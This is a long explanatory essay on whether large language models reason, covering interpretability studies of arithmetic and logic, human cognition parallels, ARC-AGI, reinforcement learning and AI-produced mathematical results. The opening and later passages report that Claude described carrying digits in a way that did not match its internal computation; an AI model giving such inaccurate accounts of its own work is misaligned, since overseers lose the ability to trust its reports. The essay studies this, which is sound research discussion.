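When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But in this conversation too, they found the same two paths behind the answer and no sign of the method Claude described. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

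The entry for 6 and 9 is part of a lookup table, but the model used it in very different contexts. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and when the researchers substituted the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Nothing in the citation mentions addition, so the model must first have recognized that an addition would help. The entry is close to what Ruthenis means by a module, and it combines memorized content with very general use.

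### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in four LLMs, including Llama3-8B, as they solved arithmetic problems with two numbers. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for high accuracy. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. If other neurons raise the probability of numbers that end in 8, and others that of numbers in the 150s, only 158 is made more likely by all of them.

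Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the order of the contributions doesn't matter. They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable type, such as those that respond to a range of results or to a particular remainder. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

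Llama3-8B had slightly more relevant heuristics on problems it got wrong than on problems it got right, but together they supported the correct answer less strongly. The researchers also followed another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, through most of its training. Its heuristics accumulated steadily, and it didn't seem to rely on a different method at any stage. By contrast, a general procedure eventually replaced memorization in the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

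### Heuristics or a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same four models and a close relative of a third, and concluded that the models do use an algorithm. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a kind of helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the size of the number, and the others place it on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two positions add up to 0.95 of a turn, so the sum ends in 95.

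To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with a different first number, then inserted the helix code for the correct one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points. Inserting the model's own activity raised it by 8.3, and inserting a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.1. In GPT-J, an LLM with six billion weights, attention heads carry the two helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices into the helix for the sum, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

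The two accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in the first account and responds to a position on the circle of ten in the second. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could likewise be responding to the size coordinate. Claude's two paths fit either description. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the level of detail, as it was when Anna and Ben both "compared cards and moved them". But the accounts do differ about whether earlier layers compute the sum in some general way before these neurons respond to it. The model has an algorithm if they do, and a bag of heuristics if each neuron detects its own pattern in the two numbers. Nobody has yet isolated such a general computation of the sum in an LLM.

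Later work suggests that whether a network learns a general algorithm or a collection of shortcuts depends on what its training data require. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a network trained on addition reliably develops circular codes when it has to write its answer as several three-digit tokens, which requires it to work out remainders. When the whole answer is a single token, several methods work, and the details of training determine which one the network learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer for multiplication that represents the carry explicitly when trained on suitably formatted data. It suggests that large models lack such a mechanism because ordinary text never required them to carry systematically. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes an intermediate account, in which LLMs represent the carry as a continuous quantity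 and round it, sometimes in the wrong direction.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions the circuits themselves, arguing that a circuit without carrying may be only an incidental part of what the model does, since carrying is essential to addition. Probes have found information about the carry inside LLMs, but no one has shown that the models use it.

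*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extends the bag-of-heuristics finding by giving three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons were largely the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. So the models don't have a separate set of heuristics for each format. The repairs reveal less about why the models failed, because the copied activity comes from layers where a probe can already read the answer. The original mistake may have happened earlier, when the model was working out which numbers to add.

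Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven LLMs questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models' preferences fitted a weighted combination of two cues, which number is larger (110) and which unit is larger (the metre). A general procedure would instead convert both lengths to the same unit. For nearly equal metric lengths, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while the lengths on a common scale explained less than 4%. The models' method works well when one quantity is much larger but becomes unreliable when the two are close, which is when a person would convert the units.

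### Logic and facts in two steps

Arithmetic might be a special case, because estimates are useful there in a way they aren't in logic. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs problems such as "A is true, B is false, and C means 'not A or not B'. Is C true?" (It is, because B is false.) They blocked information from each part of the problem at one layer after another. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so the models weren't merely following the order of the text.

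One would expect an algorithm to work in an orderly sequence of stages, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the researchers analysed only pairs of problems that a model had answered correctly both before and after they changed a fact. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got 75% of the pairs right, but Llama-3.1-8B got 38% and Mistral-7B 35%. Random guessing would give 25%, so many of the weaker models' successes may have been luck. Second, the stages don't show what happens within them. An expression with two variables has only four combinations of true and false, so a model could look up the result as easily as derive it.

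A clearer case of an algorithm comes from a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through tree diagrams. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the network's general method is to start at the goal and work backward, one level per layer, and it can follow several parts of the path at once. If the path is too long for its layers, the network falls back on a shortcut, a heuristic that looks one step ahead.

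LLMs show a similar mixture when they combine two facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found activity representing Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with activity representing California, taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had made the inference in two steps. But they also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas and supported the same answer. Almost every prompt they studied involved several such paths at once.

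Shortcuts can account for much of a model's apparent skill. Pan and colleagues report that in one set of experiments, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers excluded questions the model could answer by direct association. The two-step method sometimes fails because the model identifies the middle term too late, leaving too few layers for the second step. Biran and colleagues often corrected this by copying activity from a later layer to an earlier one, which in effect gave the model more layers.

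According to the survey, small transformers trained on symbolic facts first memorize the combinations and later learn to derive them with the two-step method. They switch sooner if the data contain many derived facts for each basic one, because the list to memorize is then long compared with the rule. Ordinary text seems to contain too few derived facts for this, although researchers can add artificial ones. This agrees with the findings on carrying, where training produces a general procedure when shortcuts become inefficient and otherwise often produces only shortcuts.

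### Whether networks are tangled inside

Even a general procedure would be hard to recognize if the network had scattered it among unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues describe typical neurons as polysemantic, meaning each has several unrelated functions. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) proposed a more pessimistic view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their "fractured entangled representation hypothesis" is that conventional training tends to split a single idea into disconnected pieces and mix things that should be independent. They compared small networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors developed pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. The researchers trained others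 with the same structure in the usual way to reproduce the finished pictures. Changing a single weight in a Picbreeder network that draws a skull could open and close the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the conventionally trained version tended to distort the picture in ways that had little to do with the skull's parts.

The two networks drew nearly the same skull, so the difference between them could not be detected from their output. How far the result applies to LLMs is less clear. Training a network on a single skull image gives it no information about mouths opening, whereas an LLM's training data includes most concepts in a wide variety of contexts.

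Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, took the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if one treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate signals. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

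These results are evidence against entanglement, at least among neurons, but not against fracture. Nikankin and colleagues identified what nearly all the important neurons responded to, but the ability to subtract was spread over thousands of them. A network can follow no simple rule even when each of its parts is easy to understand. The study of equations, word problems and code is better evidence against fracture, because a badly fractured model would have needed a separate set of neurons for each format.

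A network's procedure can also look more complicated than it is because it was analyzed the wrong way. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they use rotations too, but that seeing this requires putting the numbers in a different order. On a clock with seven hours, that order can be the successive powers of 3, which are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 minus 7 is 5. In this order, multiplication becomes addition, and the few frequencies the network uses become visible.

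### How people add

People mix methods as well. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Siegler gave young children a series of addition problems and asked how they had solved each one. Earlier researchers had concluded from average solution times that children start with the larger number and count up from there. Siegler found that they did this on only about a third of the problems. On others they remembered the answer, counted from one, or split the sum into easier parts. Yet the average times had fitted the counting theory well. This is a reason for caution when researchers average a network's activity over many prompts and find that one formula fits.

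Estimation and exact calculation can also be separate in people. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who accepted 2 + 2 = 5 but immediately rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He seemed to have kept something like Claude's approximate path and lost the exact one.

Claude's false account of its method has a close human parallel too. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave children problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. Many children began to answer so quickly that they must have noticed the last two numbers cancel, yet they still said they had added and then subtracted. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right more often than any other. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost nobody accepted that its position could have mattered.

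People report their methods more accurately when they have gone through the steps deliberately, as Sara does when she carries. They usually need paper for long numbers, so the fairest comparison with Sara is an LLM that writes out its working. The studies of single tokens are closer to asking an adult to answer at a glance. An LLM can write out column addition correctly, but according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, nobody had yet shown that a model trained to reason in this way uses a conventional algorithm internally.

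### What present methods can explain

Most of these findings come from problems with one-token answers, in models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Researchers also tend to analyse only the problems a model gets right, so they know less about what causes its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, and that a model might divide up the problem in ways people wouldn't recognize. The models they studied represent several digits as one token, which makes column addition awkward. A model with single-digit tokens might learn something different.

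The findings about Claude have their own limits. The tracing method behind them, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced, works on an approximation of the model. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

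One traced example can prove that a model sometimes uses a shortcut, but proving that a single procedure produces all its answers in some domain would require something much closer to a complete explanation. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, the first-listed researcher on the Claude study, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was giving up complete explanation as its main aim because it had proved so difficult. It would focus instead on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

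## Learning from experience and forming new concepts

Training produced the procedures inside an LLM, whether they are general algorithms or shortcuts. By contrast, the woman who prepared for a game of tic-tac-toe may have worked out for herself that a fork creates two threats at once. If so, she finished the hour with a new concept that nobody had given her.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills a person already has, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Fluid reasoning usually declines from early adulthood, but vocabulary, which is part of crystallized intelligence, often keeps growing into a person's sixties. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis wrote that LLMs have a wealth of crystallized intelligence but no fluid intelligence.

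The distinction is hard to apply because people make new concepts out of old ones. A fork combines "threat", "two" and "at once", so a system that combines stored parts may be doing the same thing the player did. Two useful tests are whether the system can later reason with the combination as a single unit and whether it still has the concept the next day.

### Trillions of words and a hundred million

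Griffiths and colleagues report that LLMs learn language from trillions of words, while people learn it from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Even one trillion is ten thousand times the higher estimate. LLMs trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, but this may not explain the gap, since children born blind learn to speak well too.

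Griffiths and colleagues attribute the gap to inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one solution over another when the data fit both. Suppose someone tells you that "1,2 → 3" is valid and asks what else might be. You could guess "3,4 → 5" by following the number line, or "3,4 → 3" because it reuses a symbol from the example. The example fits both guesses. Babies seem to be born with a tendency to track objects and look for causes, whereas a transformer starts with random weights.

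### Backpropagation and the brain

LLMs and brains probably also differ in how they correct mistakes. Backpropagation changes the connection from one unit to another in proportion to the activity of the first and the error of the second. The difficulty is in finding the error of a unit in the middle of the network, which has no correct answer of its own. For a unit *j*, ignoring a factor for how sensitive the unit is to its input,

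error of *j* = sum of (connection from *j* to *k*) × (error of *k*)

over all the units *k* that *j* feeds. If *j* has connections of 2 and −1 to two output units whose errors are 0.3 and 0.5, its error is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A computer can look up the 2 and the −1, but a neuron sends its signals in one direction. To do the same calculation, the brain would need a second set of connections running backward with matching strengths. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, dismissed this as unrealistic in 1989. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections can have random strengths, because the forward connections gradually adjust until the feedback becomes useful. But simple versions of this method later did much worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks.

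Rafal Bogacz and colleagues suspect that the brain uses a better learning rule than backpropagation. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, though it still smells the fish. Backpropagation would weaken the pathway that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less salmon next time. In their alternative, the network first settles into the pattern of activity it should have had and then changes its connections, which protects the expectation of salmon.

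Reinforcement learning has a closer counterpart in the brain. Many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and some reinforcement learning algorithms calculate the same difference. Researchers still don't know how the brain corrects the connections deep inside it.

### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested it with made-up words. When people are told that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue circle, and "dax fep" three red circles, most conclude that "lug fep" means three blue circles. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of such puzzles and changed the words' meanings each time, so memorizing them didn't help. The network learned to work out the meanings from the examples in each puzzle.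 It did about as well as people on new puzzles and made some of the same mistakes.

Griffiths and colleagues use results like this to answer the objection that deep learning systems need too much data to learn. Ordinary text also contains many small tasks, and training on them gives an LLM its ability to learn in context. The fair comparison would then be between a newborn's brain and a trained network, because evolution has already given the brain a kind of training.

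Evolution can't have given people anything like the stock of knowledge in an LLM. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. A network with a trillion weights takes up over a thousand times as much space, even at one byte per weight. Evolution could have given people a compact set of good biases, which would help explain why they need so little text. Meta-learning shows that neural networks can learn quickly once they are trained, at least on tasks similar to those they were trained on, but it doesn't show that they can reach that point with as little training as people need.

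### Fixed weights and lasting memories

After release, an LLM's weights normally stay the same until its developer trains a new version. One reason is a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the sums it had learned earlier. The same weights stored both sets of facts, so learning the second set overwrote the first.

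The brain seems to avoid this by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, while the cortex learns from them slowly. In 1953, surgeons removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. He could still follow a conversation, but he forgot it within minutes and remembered almost nothing that happened to him after the surgery. His measured intelligence stayed above average. A person can therefore keep their general reasoning ability while forming few new long-term memories, so fixed weights alone don't prove that an LLM can't reason.

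Like the amnesic patient Henry Molaison, an LLM knows a great deal about the time before a certain date and depends on notes for what came later, although its context window holds far more than he could keep in mind. But Molaison got better with practice at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. A network with fixed weights can't improve in this way. And someone who loses each new idea within minutes will have difficulty building on it.

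### The case that something is missing

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks the problem is more basic than memory. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a neural network as a curve fitted to its training data. In his view, an LLM has stored millions of small programs for processing text, and a prompt retrieves one of them or a blend of several. This allows "local generalization" to situations close to the training data, while people can achieve "extreme generalization". For example, a network that learned to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error might need millions of launches, but engineers with a physical theory can succeed within a few.

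Some of Chollet's evidence is out of date. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with equal weights was so common in its training data. Chollet also cites an accuracy of about 70% on addition. His central claim is that a network can't put together a new program for a new problem. This reasonably describes a single forward pass, but a model that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is visibly putting together a program.

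Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inspire AI, uses the chess program AlphaZero to distinguish learning from imitation. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch by playing against itself and changing its weights after each batch of games. A second network trained to imitate its moves at every stage might play like AlphaZero on its first day or its last. To keep improving beyond the last recorded game, however, the second network would have to reproduce within its own activity what millions of weight changes had done in AlphaZero. Byrnes thinks that people learn as AlphaZero did and that LLMs began as imitations of what people had written.

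LLMs no longer learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning changes their weights according to what works, as it did for AlphaZero, and can take them beyond the human examples they learned from. But this happens before release, on problems the developer chose. Byrnes's argument therefore still applies to a model that must spend a year learning an unfamiliar job, unless its notes can substitute for changes to its weights.

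David Deutsch holds that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations and that science begins when someone sees a problem, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said he would.

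This is a strange test for reasoning, because a graduate student who is assigned a problem may reason as well as one who picks her own. The explanation would also be weak evidence by itself, because people and models can both misdescribe how they reached an answer or a choice. Claude said it had carried a 1 when it hadn't, and shoppers choosing among identical stockings cited quality as their reason.

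### ARC-AGI

In 2019, Chollet published a test of fluid intelligence now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the final test puzzles are secret.

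| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | about 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, with very heavy computation | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | leading models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% |

GPT-4o answered more or less directly, while o3 wrote long chains of thought. Chollet called o3's result a real advance in adapting to new tasks. The second version of the test came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles, and the best models scored in single digits. Less than a year later, Deep Think had solved most of them. Developers train their models on puzzles of the same type, which surely helps, as practice helps people with intelligence tests. But the test puzzles are secret, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

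The third version consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people, who can solve all the games. The models of March 2026 are now several generations old, so their scores are a baseline for measuring progress and don't describe current AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (late November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the main differences between them and AI.

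In 2023, one of Ruthenis's readers predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in LLMs, which would then improve continuously. Ruthenis expected a sharp transition. Scores on each version of ARC-AGI rose sharply, but that doesn't prove Ruthenis right. If all the puzzles on a test are about equally hard, a system that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then pass most of them within a short period.

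### What reinforcement learning adds

The change from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether this kind of training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use the old ones more reliably. They compared models before and after training and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

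1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 10% to 80% but lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 40% on average and the original only 5.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

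Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Because a model can guess a numerical answer correctly, the researchers also read some of the written solutions to hard problems and found correct reasoning in them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly drawn out abilities the original models already had, and that some of those abilities were lost in training.

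Lifan Yuan and colleagues obtained a different result later that year. They taught an LLM several functions with meaningless names, each of which changed a string of letters, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function after another. The model then solved problems that combined more functions than it had practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect.

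*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) helps explain when such gains occur. It analyses a simple transformer that is rewarded only for correctly finding the end of a chain of links. If the training data include enough short chains, the network learns to write out one link at a time, and this method also works on longer chains. If all the chains are long, the network almost never succeeds by chance, so it gets too few rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning can thus only strengthen what a model sometimes does already, but as the model succeeds more often, it becomes able to solve harder problems.

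The difference between training that adds an ability and training that draws one out becomes less meaningful as solutions get longer. If a proof has a hundred steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The proof is in one sense already there, but too rare for anyone to obtain in practice. If training raises the model's success on each step to 99%, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time.

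### The tests of 2023 and the mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis thought that success at a new game would prove little about an LLM's creativity. He thought inventing a new field of science would be definitive evidence, but expected that only a strongly superhuman system could do it.

The scientific breakthroughs he had found missing in 2023 came in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 major results, by Aaronson's (2026) count in *The Mathocalypse*. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The formal proof, which a computer can check, is 17 million lines long.

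No one has shown that an AI system has founded a field. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Some of the proofs do contain new objects. One of OpenAI's 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area depend on codes, which are ways of writing information so that a few spot checks reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code",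 unlike the two that researchers would normally have tried. The code plays the same role as the fork in tic-tac-toe, since the model had to invent the code and then use it as a unit in further reasoning.

Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and she suspects a proof with a more natural code exists. The code won't be available to the model that invented it unless someone puts the paper in its context window or trains a later model on it. Mathematicians also get most of their concepts from other people's papers, so this differs less from human mathematics than it may seem.

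Founding a field would pass Ruthenis's test and show that a model can reason, but failing the test wouldn't show that it can't, since nearly all people would fail too and they can reason. Patel's second essay suggests a test with more room for partial success, in which an AI is trained only on texts written before 1700 to see how fast it arrives at general relativity. The model could not have learned later concepts from its training data, although there might be too few such texts to train a capable LLM at all.

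### Finding the cheapest network

One result from November 2026 is simple enough to examine closely. Suppose a company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, by cable. The possible links are AB for $1 million, CD for $2 million, AC for $3 million, BC for $4 million and BD for $5 million. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree.

Otakar Borůvka published a method in 1926 that first selects each town's cheapest link, which is AB for A and B and CD for C and D. Connected towns form a group, and the next round selects each group's cheapest link to another group, which here is AC. The total cost is $6 million. Each round at least halves the number of groups, so *n* towns need at most log₂ *n* rounds, or about 20 for a million towns. If the method checks all *m* links in every round, the work grows in proportion to *m* log *n*.

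Computer scientists wanted a method whose work grows only in proportion to *m*, the time it takes to read the list of links. In the 1990s, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one that flips coins:

1. Run three of Borůvka's rounds, which leaves at most *n*/8 groups.
2. Pick about half of the remaining links at random and find the cheapest network among those.
3. Discard every link that is the most expensive in a loop it forms with this network, since the best solution can't need it. On average, no more than *n*/4 links survive.
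4. Find the cheapest network among the survivors.

Steps 2 and 4 are smaller problems of the same kind. Counting groups and links together, their sizes are *n*/8 + *m*/2 and *n*/8 + *n*/4, which add up to (*n* + *m*)/2. The total size therefore halves at each level, and with *c* as the work per item, the average total is at most

*c*(*n* + *m*)(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*c*(*n* + *m*)

Without coin flips, nobody knew how to choose a good sample quickly enough. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle came within a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any list a computer could store. The remaining question had no practical importance, but it stayed open for another 26 years. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Moshkovitz had spent about two of those years working on it.

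On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which removes the extra factor without using randomness. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own work was checking the result, then simplifying and clarifying it. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) has already built on their paper to study how many comparisons the problem requires.

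In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) described a method without coin flips and proved that no other such method could beat it by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was. Their proof covers all methods that use the costs only by comparing them, which is the standard form of the problem. If the new algorithm is of this kind, theirs must be just as fast up to a constant factor. People would then have had a linear-time algorithm since 1999 without knowing it, and the AI would have supplied the reason so few comparisons are enough.

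Retrieval can't explain this, because the answer wasn't in the training data, and specialists had failed to find it in decades of work. If a student had contributed the same ideas, her colleagues would call them original. This counts heavily against the claim that LLMs can only repeat or blend what they have read, unless "blending" is broad enough to include what researchers do.

The result is weaker evidence about how the model reasons. Nobody has traced the ideas to anything inside Astra. They might have come from a general ability to form concepts, or from a very large number of attempts to combine known techniques, as Ruthenis's tree of modules would suggest. People had already posed the problem, defined success exactly and built most of the theory around it. Three human experts had also simplified the published version, so it reveals little about how clearly the model understood its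 own ideas.

### Problems with checkable answers

In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) gives three reasons why mathematics has suited AI so well. Anyone can check a proof objectively, finding one requires no physical experiments, and there is plenty of good data to learn from. Tao calls AI's abilities "extremely jagged" because they are much weaker on tasks that lack these features. Even in mathematics, most frontier problems remain unsolved after enormous amounts of computation.

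Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel thinks Ord's objection matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because a laboratory needs changes that make training work better rather than profound new theories, and it can measure whether those changes work.

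Patel still thinks that current models lack basic abilities to learn. In his reply to critics, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. He expects AI researchers, who are increasingly AI systems themselves, to develop the missing abilities. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters a new game.

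In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published three days before Patel's essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They regard AI as transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do.

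Patel and Kapoor's group agree that the gap exists, but the gap alone doesn't show that people and LLMs reason differently. People also learn best from clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are regular enough to learn from and feedback is good, as in chess or firefighting, and that people who pick stocks or forecast politics usually don't develop it. An LLM may be brilliant at proofs and mediocre at editing videos because it has had far more feedback on proofs. But a newly hired video editor becomes useful after a few weeks of vague comments from one employer, and a model with fixed weights has to get the same benefit from its notes.

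## Whether networks and brains arrive at the same representations

LLMs and children learn from very different material, but they might organize concepts in the same way, with dogs close to wolves and far from cars. According to the universality hypothesis about representations, all sufficiently capable systems end up with the same organization, whatever they are made of and however they learned.

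Whether networks and brains arrive at the same representations is a separate question from whether they are computationally universal. Rule 110 can run any program, but it has no representation of a dog unless someone writes a program that contains one. A network that classifies photographs in a single forward pass isn't a universal computer, yet its representation of dogs could closely resemble a person's.

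Hardly anyone denies that networks and brains have something in common. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) distinguish universal alignment, in which all well-trained systems share a representation, from partial alignment, in which some systems share some of their representations. Researchers disagree about which of these the evidence supports, and why.

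### Two ways to measure similarity

A brain scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records how strongly each one responds to a picture. To compare a network with a brain, researchers can show both the same pictures and predict each voxel's response from the activity of the network's units:

predicted response = *w*₁ × (unit 1) + *w*₂ × (unit 2) + …

Researchers choose the weights *w* using some of the pictures and test the predictions on others. A network can predict well even if many of its units don't help, because it may have thousands of units and researchers can weight the helpful ones more heavily. Bosch and colleagues warn that this flexibility can hide important differences. Networks with very different designs now predict brain activity about equally well.

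The other method compares which items each system treats as alike. Suppose a network with two units and a brain region with three voxels respond to three pictures as follows:

| Picture | Network | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| cat | (4, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| car | (0, 4) | (5, 4, 3) |

The two systems have different numbers of parts, so we can't compare their responses directly. But we can calculate the distance between two pictures within each system. In the network, the distance between the dog and the cat is √((4 − 4)² + (0 − 1)²) = 1. The next table gives all the distances and adds a second network, which sorts pictures by colour. The dog and the car are black, and the cat is white.

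| Pair | Brain region | First network | Colour network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| cat and car | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| dog and car | 5.4 | 5.7 | 1.0 |

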